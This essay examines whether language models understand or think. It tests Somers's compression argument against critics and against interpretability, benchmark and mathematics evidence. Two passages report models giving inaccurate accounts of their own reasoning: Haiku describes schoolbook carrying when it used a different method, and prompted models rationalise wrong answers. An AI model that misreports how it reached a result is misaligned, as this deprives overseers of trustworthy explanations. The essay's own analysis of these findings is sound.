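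The slogan "understanding is compression" is therefore too loose. Somers's definition, as Newport reports it, is safer because it requires the model to make predictions, which rules out the compressor that stores only the key. It doesn't rule out the stenographer, whose shorthand may help predict the next abbreviation. The second premise must also require that the model be a model of the thing one claims to understand.

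The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang agreed that language models compress text, but he saw this as a weakness. In The New Yorker in February 2023, he called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail, and when someone opens it, the software fills the gaps with a plausible approximation. Chiang thought ChatGPT did the same with text, which would explain why it invents facts. He also thought people mistake its paraphrases for comprehension. He granted that the best way to compress a million sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic, but he doubted that GPT-3 had done so because it was bad at adding large numbers.

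The comparison explains invented facts well, but losing detail isn't a sign of failing to understand. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) gives the example of someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground and remembers "big scary dog near kids". Besides, a JPEG can only give back a worse version of the original picture, whereas ChatGPT gave Max correct advice about pipes that were probably not in its training data. GPT-3's bad arithmetic was a good reason to doubt that it had learned the rules of arithmetic, but no reason to think that compression couldn't produce them.

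### Does a predictor need a world model?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given a well-known argument for the third premise. Suppose a detective story ends just as the detective is about to name the culprit. Sutskever argues that a model needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the plot to predict the next word well, because a stock guess such as the butler won't always be right. Queloz and Beckmann describe this idea as one of the two that drove the recent progress in AI.

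The argument is good, but the incentive to learn the plot is smaller than it sounds. With eight equally likely suspects, knowing the culprit saves three bits. Encoding a whole novel of half a million characters takes about 330,000 bits at Chinchilla's rate on Wikipedia. A model can reduce its error much more by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, and the plot becomes worth learning only after those gains are mostly exhausted. This may help explain why small models produce fluent nonsense, and why larger ones with more training might do better.

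Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects the premise altogether. In 2021, she and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability without understanding what they mean. In a passage Rapaport quotes, they wrote that a language model has no intent to communicate and no model of the world or of its reader's mind. They said it couldn't have any of these because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

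That last step is the weak one. As the forum post *Against LLM Reductionism* points out, someone can know that engineers trained a model to predict tokens without knowing how the model does it or what abilities can arise along the way. Rapaport compares describing a model as predicting tokens to answering "firing neurons" when someone asks what he is doing. The answer would be true, but he is also writing an essay. He also notes that Bender's explanation seems to allow that a machine could acquire what it lacks if its training included sharing thoughts with someone.

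Rapaport's reason for calling the parrot a red herring doesn't help Somers, however. Rapaport follows Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine by its conversation, and a judge in Turing's test sees only the output. Somers defines thinking by what goes on inside the machine, so a machine could fool every judge and still not meet his definition. Rapaport also doubts the third premise. He writes that even if language models form some kind of world model, it isn't clear that they use it. Arguments about training can't settle that, so researchers have to look inside the networks.

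### An argument about a word

Programmers who argued about the essay online complained that nobody had defined "thinking", a word that people developed for humans and, to a lesser extent, animals. They said the debate would never end without an analysis of what the word means. Bender makes a related complaint in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia-style article. She writes that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term when researchers coined it in the 1950s and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots, which she regards as separate, purpose-built systems. She writes that discussions without working definitions "risk incoherence".

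This criticism applies less to Somers than to most people, because he gives a working definition and applies it to one kind of system. Bender's insistence on separate systems also fits language models badly, because a single model can translate, answer questions and, as Delétang and colleagues found, compress speech.

The trouble with his definition is that it is so broad. A weather-forecasting program predicts using a model of the atmosphere that is far smaller than the records it accounts for, so it would count as understanding the weather. Queloz and Beckmann say something similar. They class large climate models with neural networks as having "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to explain or teach. Somers could agree and add that understanding comes in degrees, and that ChatGPT's covers far more of the world. Many people will feel that he then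 no longer means what they mean by understanding.

In 1950 Turing called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion, but predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport notes that the word "computer" went through a similar change. In Turing's 1936 paper it always meant a person, but by 1950 Turing had to distinguish human computers from digital ones. Rapaport thinks the general public has begun to treat chatbots as intelligent, but that educated opinion is divided.

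Even so, the choice of word matters. Queloz and Beckmann argue that people talk about understanding because it helps them decide whom to trust. A student who has memorised the answers and one who has understood the subject may get the same marks, but only the second is likely to cope with an unfamiliar question. Turing similarly observed that examiners use oral questions to find out whether someone has learned a thing "parrot fashion". If Somers is right, language models should often cope with situations nobody has written about, like Max's pipes. If Bender is right, they should fail when they can't rely on familiar phrases. People can test these predictions without agreeing on what "thinking" means.

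### The warning

Somers ends the essay by warning, as Kharbach reports it, that learning how thinking works could be a supreme achievement for science and also "our most dangerous discovery". Kharbach shares the worry and adds that people who work out how intelligence works might unlock something they can't fully control.

The warning follows from the argument. If understanding comes from compressing experience, rather than from something peculiar to brains, then anyone with enough data and computing power can make more of it. They don't need a settled theory of thought first. Engineers built these systems without one, and researchers are still working out what is inside them.

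## Does the evidence support him?

Newport liked Somers's essay because Somers looked at how language models work before drawing conclusions from what they do. He contrasted Somers with the biologist Bret Weinstein, who had said on Joe Rogan's podcast that a language model runs "little experiments", much as a baby does, to learn what to say when it wants something to happen. Newport objected that the same unchanging network produces every word of every reply. He wrote that such a network can't want anything, has no model of its world that it can update, and "doesn't plot or plan or learn". He still agreed with Somers that a fixed network can hold and apply a great deal of understanding.

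Newport concluded only that these systems aren't conscious, and Somers never claimed they were. But whether they can plan and learn matters to Somers's argument too. His first two premises define understanding, and nobody can test a definition by examining a network. His third premise is a factual claim that language models build compressed models of things and use them to predict. That claim would look doubtful if the networks could never prepare for anything beyond the next word or adjust to an unfamiliar situation.

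### Tracing a computation

The best-known attempt to check is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, arrived at particular answers.

Individual artificial neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. So the team trained a stand-in network to reproduce the work of Haiku's neurons with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. A feature often matches something a person can name, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the final word, dropped the weak links, and grouped similar features by hand. This gave them a wiring diagram for a single answer. Because the stand-in copies Haiku imperfectly, they treated each diagram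 as a hypothesis and tested it by turning features up or down in Haiku itself and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

In one experiment, researchers asked Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. The researchers' diagram of Haiku's computation contained both a direct link from Dallas to Austin and a longer route through Texas. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. Then they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a question about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

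The last result is the most persuasive, because a memorised sentence about Dallas couldn't have produced Sacramento. The network had stored the relation between states and capitals in a form that still worked when researchers changed the state halfway through. That relation is a small model of something outside the text, and Haiku used it to predict a word, as Somers's third premise requires.

The rhyming experiment tested whether Haiku plans ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had produced any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and find a rhyme at the end. The "rabbit" features also helped select the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku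 wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

So Newport was wrong to say that a fixed network can't plan, at least over the length of a line. Jack Lindsey, the paper's lead author, told his father Brink Lindsey (2026), in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, that a language model predicts the next token in the way that a musician plays the next note while thinking about the notes to come. But planning a rhyme is very different from having the wants and doing the experiments that Weinstein described, and Newport's objection to those still holds.

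Two less famous results from the same paper fit Somers's argument even better, because they concern compression. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The researchers found that the same 6-plus-9 feature was active when Haiku predicted the end time of an astronomical observation and the publication year of a journal volume. A network that reuses one small addition table in all these places doesn't have to memorise each case, which is the kind of compression Baum had in mind. This reuse also partly answers Ted Chiang's doubt that these models learn arithmetic at all. But when asked how it had got 95, Haiku described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as a schoolchild would, instead of the method it had used, so Rapaport was right to be suspicious of such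 explanations.

Haiku also used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, while other features represented the language. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a suitable synonym in each language.

All of these are selected successes. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in about half of the poems. The stand-in also doesn't explain attention, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another. Anthropic said its researchers needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of only tens of words. The experiments show that a language model can work through an internal model of its subject, but not how often ChatGPT does so or whether it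 did when Max photographed the pipes.

### Information that a network doesn't use

Researchers outside Anthropic have since looked for planned rhymes in models that anyone can download. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the upcoming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break. The probe worked in all three families, and better in larger models. They then used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Patching at the line break had a real effect in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others had the information at the line break but continued to rely on the rhyming word in the first line.

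This is an example of Rapaport's worry that a language model might form a world model but not use it. A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. The Dallas experiment showed this with an intervention, but many other claims about what language models "know" rest on probes alone.

*What's the plan?* (2026) offers more support for planning. It reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 downloadable models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, and describes mechanisms that resemble Haiku's. The two papers measure planning differently, so it isn't yet clear how much they disagree. *What's the plan?* also points to a less flattering kind of planning, in which a model nudged by the prompt toward a wrong answer often writes out reasoning that justifies it. Something in the network must already favour that answer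 before the reasoning begins.

Somers's case doesn't depend on his argument about rhymes, because a network could predict from a compressed model without choosing the last word of a line in advance.

### Is language the wrong place to look?

Benjamin Riley, who founded a venture that explains human cognition and generative AI, made a broader objection in The Verge in November 2025, the month Somers's essay came out. In an extract in beSpacific's *Large language mistake*, he argued that for all their alleged complexity, chatbots "really are models of language". In the passage in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, he added that human thinking is largely independent of language, so he saw little reason to expect better models of language to match or surpass human intelligence.

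The neuroscience comes mainly from a 2024 review in Nature by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson. Brain scans show that the regions people use to understand and produce sentences respond very little during arithmetic or logic problems. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after a stroke, can still do sums, play chess and work out what caused what. Other people speak fluently but have trouble reasoning. The three researchers concluded that language is mainly a tool for communicating thoughts.

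This is good evidence that people can think without language, but it doesn't show that a system trained on language can't think. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley by rollofthedice2, makes the same point. In the neuroscience, "language" means a particular system in the brain. In chatbot training, it means a huge amount of text, much of which people wrote after some thinking that didn't rely on that system. This text can include pages of worked sums. We can find out whether a network has learned to add from such pages only by examining the network, and Haiku had learned to.

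Lindsey and colleagues found a rough division within Haiku's network. Features near the input and output tend to belong to a particular language, while those in the middle layers are more often shared between languages. This fits badly with the idea that everything inside a language model is language, though it doesn't make the network brain-like.

Riley's evidence does rule out fluency as an argument for Somers's conclusion. If some people can speak fluently and reason poorly, then a machine's fluent prose is weak evidence that it reasons, as Hofstadter used to warn. Somers needs evidence of what the networks compute, so the Dallas experiment supports his case more than articulate replies do.

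### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that current tests of AI can supply that evidence. She was Hofstadter's doctoral student and wrote a program that solved his letter puzzles. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she describes systems that do very well on hard problems but fail on easy ones in ways no person would.

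High scores can mislead. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, probably because it had seen the earlier ones in training. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but the models they tested did substantially worse on problems like this. Mitchell also describes a network that was very accurate at spotting malignant skin lesions, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler.

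The ruler example raises the same problem for Somers's second premise as the stenographer's shorthand. The network had found a compact pattern that predicted well, but the pattern was a feature of the photographs rather than the disease. Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt the control experiments psychologists use with babies and animals, which are good at detecting this kind of shortcut.

Mitchell concludes that whatever world models these systems have, if any, "are not like ours". She was blunter in a March interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, where she said that making sense of new situations takes world models and a capacity for analogy, and that large language models didn't yet have that kind of capacity.

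Mitchell is right about controls, but her examples are getting old. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the skin-lesion study from 2018. Somers could also accept "not like ours", since Hofstadter had told him much the same.

A newer test better shows how uneven the leading models still are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people and would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family.

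Much of that fall comes from asking four times and requiring every answer to be right. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are random, gets all four right only about 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). If the models had a few complete blind spots and were otherwise perfect, the two scores would be almost the same. The results look more like scattered slips by systems that can usually do the task. Those slips make the systems harder to rely on, but they are weak evidence that the systems lack a model of what they are being asked about.

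However, Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. Somers's best anecdote, in which Max got good advice about his pipes, depends on a photograph, and visual perception is where even much later models are least dependable.

### Games without instructions

A comment under Slashdot's post about Riley describes a game of hangman with GPT-5. The chatbot explained the rules and said it had chosen a five-letter word, which turned out to be "wailm". In a later round, it accepted every letter the player guessed until the letters spelled "sapper". The commenter concluded that GPT-5 couldn't understand the rules. A simpler explanation is that it had nowhere to store a secret word. The conversation contained only the blanks and the guesses, and if nothing else carries over between turns, the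 program has to invent the word as it goes along.

Memory of this kind makes a surprisingly large difference in ARC-AGI-3, which comes close to testing understanding in Somers's sense. The system plays a series of unfamiliar turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal. It has to explore, build a model that predicts what each action will do, and use that model to win. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a special setup. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

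The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other setup, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, showed a similar gap, scoring 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

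The standard score is better for comparing companies, because the adapter suits one company's models. The score with the adapter seems fairer for judging whether the system can understand a new game, since the people who set the human baseline could remember their reasoning between moves.

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into logical rules, written in a shorthand it had made up, and used them to keep track of the game and plan its moves. A compact description that generates predictions about an unfamiliar world is almost exactly what Baum meant by understanding. Gary Marcus had said for years that AI would need to build and manipulate symbolic world models, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he was impressed and accepted that the system does this. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he complained that outsiders know little about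 how the system works.

This is the strongest evidence for the third premise, and it also means Newport's argument needs a correction. The weights stay fixed during a game, as he said, but together with a growing record of notes and reasoning they form a model that the system can update. One of Newport's commenters had pointed out that AI agents were already predicting tokens inside a feedback loop.

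GPT-6 Astra's success is weaker evidence for Sutskever's claim that text prediction alone produces a world model. After leading models have learned to predict text, companies now train them heavily on problems with checkable answers, so we can't tell from Astra's success which part of its training taught it to play.

### A proof nobody had written

Riley also argued, according to a Slashdot user's summary, that people create knowledge when they grow dissatisfied with their metaphors, as Einstein did, whereas AI can at best rearrange old metaphors in interesting ways. This claim was tested in mathematics a year later.

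The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to x, π(x), can differ from a standard estimate, Li(x), the area under the curve 1/ln t from 2 to x. It is equivalent to saying that the error, |π(x) − Li(x)|, never exceeds some constant times √x ln x. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

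No training text contained this proof, so Claude can't have been repeating it. That is strong evidence against the picture of a parrot and, in this instance, against Mitchell's worry about contaminated tests. Riley could reply that combining two existing ideas is still rearrangement, but so is much of human mathematics. His better reply is that at least the dissatisfaction was human, because Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student.

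The proof is weaker evidence about Somers's third premise than the games are. It is a library of about 17 million lines in a formal language, and although a computer can check every line, the check doesn't show how Claude arrived at its suggestion. The format also fits poorly with a theory that equates understanding with compactness. Formal proofs spell out steps that mathematicians would skip, so the length doesn't show that the idea behind the proof is long. But TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) described the proof as unreadable to humans, and Alpöge published no ordinary paper to explain it.

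Human experts had made more progress with an earlier AI proof, of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they had unpacked it by October, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". By Baum's standard, whoever or whatever reduces those 17 million lines to a proof that people can read will have the best understanding of the full hypothesis.
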